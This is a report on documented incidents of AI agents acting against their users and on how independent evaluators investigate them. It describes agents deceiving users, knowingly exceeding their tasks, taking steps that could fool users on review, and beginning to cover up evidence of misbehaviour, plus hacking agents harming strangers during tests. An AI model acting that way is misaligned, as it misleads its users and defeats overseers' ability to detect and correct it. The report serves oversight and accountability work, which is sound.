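Public knowledge of earlier incidents comes largely from what companies chose to reveal. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

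METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

The list doesn't show how often agents misbehave or which company's models are worst. Anthropic accounts for almost half the entries because it published more detail than its competitors. METR also left out most of its own cases. It found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the most interesting after a quick review. A Claude model assigned the final scores, often from brief public descriptions.

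No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that hid its actions successfully would probably not be on the list. By October, METR was warning that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Independent investigations and their terms

On 28 July, METR called for companies to record such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks an investigation should establish whether the agent deceived anyone, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and which parts of its training encouraged its behaviour. Investigators would also assess whether the developer's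 planned remedies address the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR would also like them to be able to retrain models without particular data to see what changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The first investigation at OpenAI, with six days on site and a narrow scope, fell well short of this. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if necessary.

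METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Both companies have since given outside evaluators access without waiting for an incident. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

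These arrangements should make it harder to overlook an incident or delay its disclosure, but they still depend on the companies' consent. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links to a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models. California's legislature has considered SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

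### Whether small evaluators can keep up

Stricter rules could leave testing to a few well-funded organisations, because a hardened sandbox, continuous monitoring and legal advice cost about as much for ten runs as for ten thousand. Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security after its incidents, which is more people than many testing organisations employ. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, but a university group cannot expect to raise that much. If such groups drop out, developers will face fewer independent checks and a narrower range of tests.

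Incidents can also interrupt outside testing. Anthropic did not announce the end of its July pause on outside cybersecurity evaluations until 31 August.

The rules could depend on how dangerous the test is. A researcher who asks a model questions without giving it tools poses little danger to strangers, and shouldn't need the containment that a hacking test does. For dangerous tests, a developer or public body could provide a secure environment in which small evaluators run their own tasks. This would spare them most of the cost but give the host some control over what they see, so the evaluators would need a guaranteed right to publish. Legal protection for good-faith testing would also help, provided it did not excuse careless containment.

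Exempting small evaluators from containment itself is harder to justify, because the people an agent attacks never agreed to the test and their losses don't depend on the evaluator's budget. Even a well-funded evaluator can have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that cannot afford to contain a hacking agent can still design tasks, check results or study models that have no access to tools.
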